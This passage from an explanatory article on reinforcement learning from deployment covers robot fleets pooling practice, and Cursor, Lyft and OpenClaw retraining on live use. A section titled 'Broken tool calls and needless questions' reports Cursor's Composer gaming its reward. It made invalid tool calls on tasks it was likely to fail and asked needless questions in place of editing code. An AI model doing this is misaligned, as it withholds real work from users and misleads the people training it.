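| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
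| Folding, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 s | two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | throughput about doubled by the second round |

The gains are measured against the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, so they come from practice and corrections. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round before it rose. The robots also did long demonstration runs, including 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. The measured tests, however, took place in the same settings as the practice, so they give little evidence of how well the improvement carries over to a different kitchen or factory.

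For T-shirts and shorts, the company trained two alternatives to RECAP on the same data. PPO, which changes the policy directly in small, limited steps, was stable only with a very tight limit on step size, and then it improved little. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies movements with a high advantage much more strongly than the rest, succeeded fairly often, but its policy was much slower. Both alternatives started from a model that had never trained with tags, so part of RECAP's lead may come from its better starting point.

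The company also removed the robot's own attempts from the data, leaving only demonstrations and corrections. The resulting policy was worse at folding T-shirts and shorts, so the robot's practice added something that people had not supplied. How much each source of data helps varies by task.

Another experiment aimed to correct a single recurring error. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Physical Intelligence presents this as learning from autonomous practice alone. But the appendix to the 2025 version of its paper also lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot achieved without help.

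### A small network that edits the large model's movements

A round of RECAP takes about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, which is too slow for fixing a problem on the spot. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced RL tokens, a method that keeps the large model fixed during practice and trains a much smaller network to adjust the large model's movements.

To prepare, Xu and colleagues collect one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task and fine-tune the large model on them. They also train an encoder that compresses the model's internal description of the scene into a single list of numbers, the RL token. A decoder has to rebuild the full description from that list, so the encoder learns to keep as much information as possible. The researchers then freeze the model and the encoder.

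On the robot, they train an actor and a critic from scratch. For most tasks, each is a network with two layers of 256 units. The critic estimates the return from the current state and the next ten actions, which cover a fifth of a second. It learns by temporal-difference learning from a replay buffer, with this target:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰Q(next state, next ten actions)

Q is the critic's estimate. The only reward is a 1 when the operator marks a success. Working in blocks of ten actions means this reward has to be passed back through fewer steps, since 20 seconds of work contains 1,000 actions but only 100 blocks.

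The actor receives the RL token, the robot's joint readings and the movement ã that the large model proposes. It outputs its own version, a, and learns to minimise:

−Q(state, a) + c‖a − ã‖²

The first term favours movements with a high estimated return, and the second penalises departures from the proposal, which keeps exploration close to movements that already roughly work. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.1 for every millimetre that the plug moves to the left, and c is 0.05. The best compromise is to move the plug 1 mm to the left of the proposed position. Doubling c would halve the shift to 0.5 mm.

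An actor that can see the proposal might copy it. To prevent this, the researchers blank out the proposal in half the training examples, so the actor must learn to produce a movement without it. The networks are small enough to train on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates per second.

### Plugging in a cable faster than a person

The tasks were driving in a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. The large model handled the easy parts, such as picking up the screwdriver, and the small network took over for the 5 to 20 seconds that needed the most precision. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that two hours of training on the Ethernet task produced only 15 minutes of robot data, because resetting the scene and other overhead took up the rest of the time.

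After training, the median attempt took 66 steps, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for human teleoperators and 228 for the original model. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had also found a technique that was not in the demonstrations. If the plug did not go in at once, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly until it slid in.

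The comparison covers only the insertion, and each attempt began with the robot already in position. The original model was reliable at this task, so most of the gain was in speed. Reliability improved more on harder tasks, such as driving in the screw, where success rose from 20% to 65%. Practice also helped when the robot did the whole screw or zip-tie task from the beginning, but mistakes in the earlier steps lowered the overall success rates.

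Xu and colleagues also used the Ethernet task to compare methods. HIL-SERL failed to learn it, but the test was hard for that method because the robot chose 50 actions a second, instead of the 10 in the original HIL-SERL system, and had no limits on the space it could explore. Fine-tuning the large model on human corrections matched the success rate of RL tokens but not their speed.

Each part of the design contributed. Replacing the RL token with a standard image-recognition network halved throughput. Removing the penalty for departing from the proposed movement hurt performance the most. An actor that wasn't given the proposed movement eventually matched the full system on this task, but it learned more slowly and failed more often while learning, which matters when failures damage real objects.

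Compressing everything into one token may not be the best choice, however. *eRLT* (2026), which also trains small networks around a frozen model, finds that using a selected part of the model's internal description can work better than using all of it, and that the best part varies by task.

### The work left for people

| | RECAP | RL tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the whole vision-language-action model | a small actor and critic |
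| What improves | a complete task lasting minutes | the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task |
| When it changes | after each round of practice | during practice |
| Practice | hundreds of attempts per round | 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data |
| What people supply | demonstrations, success labels, resets and often corrections | demonstrations, success labels, resets, the moment of handover and optional corrections |

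Both methods need a person to reset the task between attempts, such as by unfolding the shirt or unplugging the cable, and to judge whether each attempt succeeded. With RL tokens, an operator also chooses when the small network takes over, although the large model can learn to make that choice after training. *ReF-HIL* (2026) suggests that human help is still normal in research on real robots. Each of its five tasks begins with 20 successful human demonstrations, and people correct the robot as it practises.

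One way to reduce this work is to move most of the practice into a learned simulator. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. Such models tend to predict success too often, because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. VLAW therefore retrains the model on a limited number of real attempts, including failures, and then uses it to generate many more attempts. A second model judges which attempts appear to succeed, and the robot learns to copy those. Success rates rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and the generated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points. Unlike RECAP, VLAW trains the policy only on successes and uses failures only to improve the simulator and the judging model.

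*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) automates part of the supervision instead. A vision-language model looks at the scene once and draws a path for the gripper. The robot's own model then proposes five movements at a time, and the software picks the one closest to the path. In real-world tests, retraining on the successful attempts worked about as well as retraining on expert demonstrations. However, the quality of the supervision depends on the accuracy of the path, and a path in a flat image cannot show how firmly to hold a cup.

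Practice on real robots may also prove unnecessary. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, with imitation on a huge scale and then reinforcement learning in simulations built from real scenes. Simulation would avoid most of the resets and breakages. But a robot could discover in simulation that wiggling a plug helps only if the simulator reproduced the plug's slight give in its socket. More generally, engineers can't easily foresee and simulate every situation a robot will meet, as Smith and colleagues point out.

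### Rounds of practice between shifts

RECAP changes the robot's weights only between periods of work. Physical Intelligence describes the updates as offline and leaves learning during data collection to future research.

As with Cursor's regularly retrained model, only the robot and its retraining process together could count as a continual learner. The combined system's lasting memory is mostly in the data. Each round starts from the same pretrained model, not the previous round's version, because the company found that this keeps the policy from drifting over several rounds. Behdin and colleagues would accept regular retraining as continual learning if the system itself decided when to retrain, but here people decide.

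RL tokens come closer to learning during operation, since the small network can improve after every attempt. In the published experiments, though, the network learned in supervised practice sessions, and the researchers then tested the finished version. The company suggests the method could run during deployment but has not yet reported a robot that keeps learning this way during its ordinary work.

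Commercial systems currently learn in rounds too. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, October 2026) describes a service in which customers upload data from their robots, start a round of fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, then run the new model on their robots.

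## Robot fleets that pool their experience

Suppose one mug in 2,000 has a cracked handle, and a robot arm drops any cracked mug it picks up. An arm that handles 100 mugs a day has about a 5% chance of picking up a cracked one each day. With sixteen arms in sixteen kitchens, the chance that at least one arm picks up a cracked mug that day is about 55%. If all sixteen run the same policy, learning from a drop in one kitchen can improve the grip in the other fifteen.

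Pooling experience across a fleet also makes a policy less dependent on the quirks of one machine. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained stool-assembly policies to copy human corrections, then tested them on two robots that had supplied no training data. Training on corrections from a single robot cut the success rate from 63% to 2%, while training on corrections from four robots raised it to 80%. The researchers suggest that the single-robot policy had adapted too closely to one workstation and one operator's habits.

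### Learning without rounds

RECAP leaves the policy unchanged while the robots collect data. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot that updates the policy while the robots work. Each robot uploads every finished attempt to a central learner, which trains continuously on new attempts and older demonstrations. The learner keeps sending out new weights, and each robot loads them between attempts so that the policy never changes during a movement.

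The researchers trained a policy for three hours to restock groceries, using one, two or four robots. The final success rate was 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80%, and four robots took 72, so four times as many robots reached that level only 2.4 times as fast.

The new attempts helped far more than additional demonstrations. Three hours of fleet practice raised a weaker starting policy from 57% to 80%, while 80 more hours of demonstrations raised it only from 58% to 61%.

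### Mixed data and a late reward

SOP mostly learned from human corrections. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) used a similar system for reinforcement learning with 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. Four robots restocked shelves, a freezer and a cooler. Of the other 12, three brewed Gongfu tea, three made fruit juice, three mixed cocktails and three packed shoes. Each attempt at these four tasks typically took three to five minutes. One policy learned all eight tasks.

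Pooled data are hard to learn from. They include expert demonstrations, attempts by older policies, recordings in which people deliberately explored failures, and new attempts that an operator may have taken over partway through. Robots load updates at different times, so even two attempts from the same minute can come from different versions of the policy. Much of the data is therefore off-policy.

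The reward also comes late, since it is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 everywhere else. A five-minute attempt contains 9,000 actions, which the policy produces in one-second chunks of 30, so one-step temporal-difference learning has to pass the reward back through 300 chunks. On the long tasks, Wang and colleagues let each target span ten chunks in the training before deployment, but they went back to one chunk during deployment because longer targets worked less well. A ten-second stretch may begin under the robot's control and end under a person's, so its result would be misleading about both.

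### An optimistic target that stays within the data

The learner trains a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return after the robot carries out chunk a in state s. The critic's target depends on the next state's value, which depends on what the robot does there. Averaging over the recorded actions would underestimate this value, because many of them came from worse policies. The critic may also greatly overrate movements that no robot has tried, so using the action with the highest estimate would overestimate the value.

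Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a middle course, which is to use a high value from among the actions in the data. Wang and colleagues do this by training a second network to predict the whole spread of the critic's estimates for recorded actions in a state. Like RECAP's value function, it assigns probabilities to 201 bins. The critic's target is then:

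target = r + γ³⁰ · quantile_τ(s′)

Here r is the reward during the chunk, s′ is the state after it, and the τ-quantile is the lowest value that is at least as high as a fraction τ of the estimates.

The cup arm's log has one handle grip worth 0.8 for every two rim grips worth 0.5. The 0.9-quantile of these values is 0.8, the value of the better grip. Kostrikov and colleagues instead used an expectile, which minimises squared errors but gives more weight to estimates above it than to those below. The 0.9-expectile is about 0.75, between the values of the two grips.

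A high quantile can also pick out the critic's mistakes. The system therefore lowers τ when the predicted spread is wide:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 × (normalised entropy)

The entropy runs from 0, when one bin has all the probability, to 1, when all bins are equally likely. Wang and colleagues set τ_base to 0.6 before deployment and 0.9 during it. Before deployment, τ averaged 0.52, close to the median, so the target became strongly optimistic only during deployment, when the robots could test its predictions.

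Adjusting τ seems to matter more than the spread itself. Before deployment, the full method averaged 0.88 across the tasks. With τ fixed at 0.52, it averaged 0.84, the same as a version that used expectiles. During deployment, the full method's lead over the expectile version grew, with scores of 0.95 and 0.88, but the researchers did not test a fixed τ at that stage.

### Turning the critic's gradient into training targets

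The critic's gradient shows which small changes to a finished movement would raise its estimated value. But a flow-based policy builds that movement from noise step by step, and at each step the network outputs a velocity, which is how fast and in what direction to shift the unfinished movement. The learning algorithm therefore has to compute how each velocity should change.

One option is to trace the gradient back through every step of the policy in training. Any distortion in that policy then multiplies from step to step, which can make the training unstable. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, trace the gradient back through a frozen copy of the original policy instead. This gives a direction g for each step, and the network learns to match a simple target:

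new velocity = original velocity + (σ²/2) · g

The number σ is a fixed noise level for that step. Ordinary regression can fit these targets, and an error in the new policy no longer affects how the gradient travels back. In theory, training leads to this policy:

new π(a) ∝ original π(a) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

A smaller λ lets the policy move further from the original. With λ = 0.3, the cup arm would raise its share of handle grips from 33% to 58%.

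The method still depends on the critic, which has learned from recorded movements but must now evaluate newly generated ones. This mattered in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), where Dong, Yoon and colleagues saved computation by skipping the tracing and scaling the final gradient according to how far the movement had progressed from noise. The shortcut worked poorly on simulated manipulation until they added a penalty that held down the critic's estimates for the policy's own movements. With the penalty, their method succeeded 75% of the time across 50 simulated tasks, compared with 68% for the best earlier method.

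### Tea, juice and cocktails

Wang and colleagues first trained the policy on 652.5 hours of existing data, including 336.6 hours of demonstrations. The fleet then worked for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours. New attempts typically reached the learner in 41 seconds, and new weights reached the robots in 38. The researchers compared the result with RECAP and HG-DAgger, a method of learning from operators' takeovers.

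| Method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most of the gain from deployment came on the long tasks, where the robots also finished about 24 seconds sooner on average than with the policy trained only on demonstrations. The grocery tasks left little room for improvement, and copying corrections worked nearly as well there.

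The 95% "average success" combines two kinds of score, so it is not the share of tasks the robots completed. Each grocery attempt counted as a success or a failure, but human evaluators scored each step of a long task as 1, 0.5 or 0. If a robot makes tea in six steps and needs a second try at one of them, it scores 0.92 and still serves the tea. A robot that completes five steps but fails the last scores 0.83, even though it may not have served the tea.

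The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. The baselines got at least as much new robot data, but they did not learn from the 188 hours of deliberately explored failures or the 128 hours of attempts by older policies. Using such data is one of the method's strengths, but some of its lead may come from having more data. The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 on the long tasks is better evidence for learning during deployment, because it compares the method with itself.

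### Using a failure to search for successes

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues introduced Collective Experience Learning, which needs no critic. The robots work without human corrections, and an operator labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy copies only successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the software searches the fleet's successes for moments similar to the attempt's last few seconds and trains the policy on those moments more often.

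Suppose the software compares only the gripper's height above the cup. In the last three frames of a failed attempt, the heights were 6, 4 and 2 cm. The shared store contains two successful runs:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Run A, height in cm | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Run B, height in cm | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The software matches the three failed frames, in order, to frames in each run, moving ahead one or two frames at a time to allow for a successful robot that moved more slowly. The best match in run A is frames 2, 4 and 5, where the heights differ from the failed attempt by 0, 0 and 1 cm, an average of 0.33 cm. The best match in run B is frames 3, 4 and 5, with an average difference of 1 cm. If the software keeps only the closest run, it selects frames 2 to 5 of run A.

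It then updates the priority of every chunk of movement in the store:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the chunk inside the selected frames

New chunks start with a priority of 0.5. Each chunk's priority then falls to 0.44 and gains the fraction of the chunk's frames that lie inside the selection. If a chunk lasts four frames, the one that starts at frame 2 of run A lies entirely inside the selection, so its priority becomes 0.44 + 1 = 1.44. The chunk that starts at frame 1 has three frames inside and gets 0.44 + 0.75 = 1.19. Chunks from run B have none inside and stay at 0.44. Training draws chunks in proportion to their priorities, so the policy now trains on the best-matching chunk of run A more than three times as often as on any chunk of run B.

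The real system compares both image features from three cameras and the robot's joint positions. The query lasts up to three seconds and stops a third of a second before the recorded end, because the last frames may show what happened after the failure. The software selects the ten closest successful runs and adds a second of movement before and after each match.

### 120 attempts on unfamiliar robots

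Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. Each policy had already learned from demonstrations and then from human corrections. They ran 120 tests of each policy, split between two robots of the same model, neither of which had supplied training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After | Human operators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
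| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The phone-packaging policy succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts (95% Wilson confidence interval, 94.1% to 99.5%). The interval for the starting policy is 71.1% to 85.5%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance in the test attempts. These intervals are calculated as if the attempts were independent, and they do not measure how much the result would vary with other test robots or another training run.

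Human corrections raised the average success rate on the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the fleet's own experience then raised it to 97.3%.

The retrieval step was essential. With 16 robots, the phone-packaging policy reached a success rate of 86.7%, but when it was trained on all successful movements equally often, it reached only 64.2%, below the 79.2% it started from. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Leaving out the extra second on each side of a match cut the success rate to 57.5%, and sending new weights to the robots five times as often cut it to 75.0%. A company starting on a new task might have to find its own good settings.

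### How many robots are enough?

Phone packaging shows the effect of fleet size most clearly. Success was 50.8% after training with 4 robots, 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Training with 4 or 8 robots made the policy worse than it was at the start. Training also lowered success on the phone charger task with two robots and on the stool task with eight.

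The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect varied enough successes to cover the ways the policy fails. Forgetting could be another cause, since the new training data included none of the earlier demonstrations or corrections. The last step of the curve, from 64 to 96 robots, could be due to chance.

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The curve therefore can't show whether 16 robots working six times as long, and collecting about as many attempts, would have matched 96.

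Adding robots helped less when the policy learned from human takeovers. Success at phone packaging rose from 65.0% with 8 robots to 67.5% with 16, while success on the stool task fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues suspect that people could not properly watch and correct so many robots.

But corrections can achieve a lot with little data. Yu and colleagues also tried a version of RL tokens, the method that trains a small network to adjust a large model's movements. With one robot, frequent human corrections and about 40 attempts, it reached 85.0% on phone packaging. The fleet method needed 16 robots to do slightly better, but it can use thousands of attempts without anyone demonstrating the right movement.

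During a run of nearly seven working hours, a fault stopped one or more of the 96 robots every 22 minutes on average. The causes included network failures, flat batteries and computers that ran out of memory. The system restarted just the affected robots, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults. Using the recorded timings, the researchers estimated that the fleet would have completed a third as many attempts if every policy update had waited for every robot to finish.

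### Score the failure or search with it?

Learning While Deploying uses failures to lower the critic's estimates, while Collective Experience Learning uses them only to choose which successes to practise. The difference matters most when an attempt is partly good, such as when a robot brews tea correctly and then knocks over the last cup. A critic can learn that the early steps led to promising states, because other attempts succeeded from those states. Collective Experience Learning copies nothing from the failed attempt, not even the correct brewing.

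The search also concentrates on the last few seconds, so when a bad grasp of the portafilter causes a failed insertion much later, it will find successful insertions, and practising them may not fix the grasp. A critic can in principle attribute the failure to the earlier grasp. If no robot has ever succeeded from a similar position, the search will find nothing useful.

But a critic can be wrong. In SOP's grocery tasks, which involved hundreds of different products, copying corrections worked better than RECAP. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning accurate values across so many situations. Copying successes avoids that problem and still makes failure-prone movements rarer, as it did with the cup arm's rim grips.

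Nobody has compared the two methods directly. Yu and colleagues' method beat RECAP on all five tasks, but this is weak evidence about critics in general. For phone packaging, RECAP got one round of training with 458 new attempts, while the 96 robots made 9,834. On present evidence, searching for successes suits a large fleet that repeats one task and already succeeds fairly often. A critic is more useful on long tasks with few complete successes, and when speed matters, since a success label does not distinguish a quick attempt from a slow one.

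### The people around the robots

| | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | demonstrations and recordings of deliberately explored failures | demonstrations and corrections |
| During fleet learning | success labels, resets and takeovers when needed | success labels, resets and safety monitoring |

Even without the takeovers, people still have a lot of work to do. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, and people had to label each one and prepare the next. If this took 30 seconds per attempt, it would keep 12 people busy without a break. Published speeds don't always include this time. For example, SOP's figures for attempts per hour leave out the time people spent resetting the scene.

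In shops and homes, people reset some of the robots' tasks through ordinary activity, as customers empty the shelves and families produce more laundry. Labelling each attempt as a success or failure is harder, because a person or a system has to check whether the robot put the right carton in the right place. Shop staff can do this, perhaps with help from stock records. In a home, the owner may notice a broken cup but is unlikely to grade every folded shirt. Pan and colleagues suggest using learned models to detect success, which would save labour but introduce labelling errors. In Collective Experience Learning, a failure that the model mistook for a success would become an example to copy.

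A chain of shops therefore seems a more natural place to start than private homes. Its branches have similar shelves and products, so experience from one is likely to help another, and trained staff can intervene. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly account for safety. Because the robots share a policy, one bad update can reach all of them.

Homes also differ from the laboratory in their internet connections. Yu and colleagues' robots worked at a single site with a dedicated 30-gigabit link to the cloud. Each robot produced 1.58 GB of data per phone-packaging attempt, about every four minutes, or a steady upload of about 53 megabits a second. A household robot would probably have to select or compress its recordings, and its owner would have to agree to send them.

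## Software retrained on live use

Software products avoid much of the labour that robot fleets need. When a programmer accepts a line suggested by a code editor, the programmer labels that attempt as a success, then sets up the next one by continuing to type. A bad suggestion usually distracts the programmer only for a moment, and the company can collect millions of records of these attempts a day.

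### Turning user behaviour into rewards

Engineers have to decide how to turn the result of each action into a reward. Cursor gives its code-completion model a positive reward when a programmer accepts a suggestion and a negative one when the programmer rejects it. The ride-sharing company Lyft uses the fare from each ride as the reward. In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model scores each answer based on the user's reply, and that score is the reward.

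None of these signals measures success directly. A programmer may accept a line and find a bug in it an hour later, or reject a correct line after deciding to write something else. A fare shows what the driver earned, but not how long the rider waited or whether someone else went without a car. Replies need the most interpretation. OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to treat every request for a change as a sign that the previous answer was bad, although users sometimes change their minds. The judge must also score a tool call as good if the tool returns no error, but an agent can delete the wrong file without causing an error.

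Explicit ratings are easier to interpret but rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how likely a chatbot's reply is to receive a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. The model therefore predicts the reaction well, but this doesn't show that the reaction identifies the most helpful reply. Used alone, the signal mainly favours a positive tone, so the researchers recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Rewarding a system for users' approval can also teach it to manipulate them.

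### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and too many wrong suggestions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the Tab model to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted, rather than using a separate filter to hide such suggestions.

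In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

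The model learns by a policy-gradient method, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward:

θ ← θ + α · average of [R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, either a particular suggestion or showing nothing. R is the reward and α is the step size. The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make the same action more likely. An accepted suggestion pushes the weights in that direction, and a rejected one pushes them a third as hard in the opposite direction. If users accept 10% of the suggestions in some situation, the average reward is −0.15, and the model gradually learns to show nothing.

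The formula requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect data from it before the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or about 25 to 33 million requests if they arrive at an even rate. Behdin and colleagues point out that this need for fresh data comes from the learning method and would exist even if programmers' habits never changed.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The 28% is probably a relative increase, in which case the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The table shows the effect for 1,000 suggestions, assuming, for illustration, that users had accepted 30% of them before.

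| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total under the simplified reward | 50 | 106 |

The total reward more than doubles, almost entirely because programmers see about 213 fewer unwanted suggestions. They get about as much help as before, with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but the figures don't show whether programmers finished their work sooner or wrote better code.

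Behdin and colleagues cite the result as a benefit of agents that never stop learning, but Cursor compared a new model with an old one. To measure the value of continued learning, it would have to update the new model for several more weeks and compare it with a copy frozen at the start of that period.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, run commands and edit code throughout a project. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training: further pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, then large-scale reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for coding agents usually takes place in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor added training on live use because engineers can simulate a computer quite accurately,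 but not the person giving the agent instructions.

Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
2. The training system uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
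4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

A retraining cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, though this leaves little time to test each one. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Each update needs a lot of data because the rewards are noisy.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small. For example, if the 3.13% fall is relative, a 20% share of dissatisfied follow-ups would drop to 19.4%. But Cursor had already used 20 times as much reinforcement learning on Composer 1.5 as on its predecessor, so the easier improvements may already have been made.

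An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of success than one the user only accepted, because the user has had time to find its faults. Faulty code can still stay in if nobody notices the fault. Cursor also derives part of the training reward from edits, so the test may partly measure the behaviour that the training rewarded.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

In one of two cases Cursor reports of Composer exploiting its reward, the model learned to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed commands to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. The training system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for making one. If an agent gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and succeeds at 20% of its attempts at a hard task, its average reward for trying is −0.6, so training makes real attempts less likely.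 Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

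Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to game its reward but makes the gaming easier to catch, because real users want their work done. They compare each instance of gaming to a bug report. This is plausible when the behaviour annoys users and the company tracks the right measure. But users' reactions did not correct the needless questions through the reward, and Cursor's staff had to notice the problem and intervene.

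### Lyft's driver values

Lyft's matching system pairs waiting riders with available drivers every few seconds. It updates its estimates as it works, whereas Cursor's models learn between releases. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains that the nearest driver is not always the best choice, because each ride also determines where that driver will be available next.

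Lyft estimates a driver's value, V(s), which is the amount a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. After each match, it updates the estimate by temporal-difference learning, with the fare as the reward. Suppose a driver in Oakland has a value of $225. A $45 ride to central San Francisco, where the driver's value would be $210, is worth 45 + 210 − 225 = $30 more than expected, ignoring discounting and cancellations. A $55 ride to a quiet suburb, where the value would be $140, is worth $30 less than expected, despite its higher fare. The system chooses the set of matches with the highest total of these differences. It calculates values as a weighted sum of factors such as location and time, because Lyft considered deep networks too opaque for such an important system.

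Lyft tested the new system with a switchback experiment, in which everyone in a region used the same algorithm while Lyft repeatedly switched between the old and new ones. Giving the new system to only half its users would not have worked, because the other half would also have benefited if it put drivers in better places. For each pair of time slots, Lyft randomly chose which algorithm to use first and used the other one second, then reversed the order the following week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed slots longer than four hours and discarded the data around each change.

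With Lyft's new system, the share of ride requests with no available driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. These measures differ from the fare that the system learns from, so they are good evidence that riders benefited too. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system in all its markets in 2021. But the experiment did not isolate the benefit of live updates, because the old algorithm did not use driver values learned this way. Some of the gain may come from looking ahead, which is also possible with fixed values.

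### Training on what the user says next

A user's reply can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a single number such as a fare cannot do. Wang and colleagues developed OpenClaw-RL, which uses these replies to train the models behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A judge model extracts hints from users' corrections, and the hints become training targets for individual tokens.

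For example, suppose a student asks the agent to stop using bold text. At one point in its original answer, the agent gave a 60% probability to starting bold text and 30% to a plain number. With the hint "write in plain text", these probabilities become 10% and 80%. The training signal for each token v is:

A(v) = w(v) × clip[log p(v | with hint) − log p(v | without hint)]

The weight w(v) is the token's original share of the probability among the most likely tokens. The clip limits the difference to between −1 and 1, so no single token dominates the update. If these are the only two tokens in the calculation, bold text gets 0.67 × (−1) = −0.67 and the plain number gets 0.33 × 0.98 = +0.33. Training therefore makes bold text less likely and the plain number more likely. A score of −1 for the whole answer would instead have made everything in it less likely, including the correct arithmetic.

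A poor hint can destabilise training by favouring words the agent almost never uses. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system picks the one that least changes the agent's list of the four most likely tokens. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, hints helped only when the system chose them this way. The agent needed an average of 12.5 sessions to learn users' preferences with this selection, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints and 15.8 when trained on scores alone.

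### The homework experiment

The main test used a 4-billion-parameter model, and a larger language model simulated three users. A student used OpenClaw to do maths homework, a teaching assistant used it to grade the work, and a teacher used it to write comments. The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and other signs of AI writing. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of feedback, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!"

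Each session began with a fixed message that did not mention these preferences. The agent passed when its first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table shows how many sessions this took, averaged over five trials, when the three users shared one model and when each had their own. Mem0 and Cognee store lessons in an external memory and leave the weights unchanged.

| Method | Shared model | Separate models |
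|---|---:|---:|
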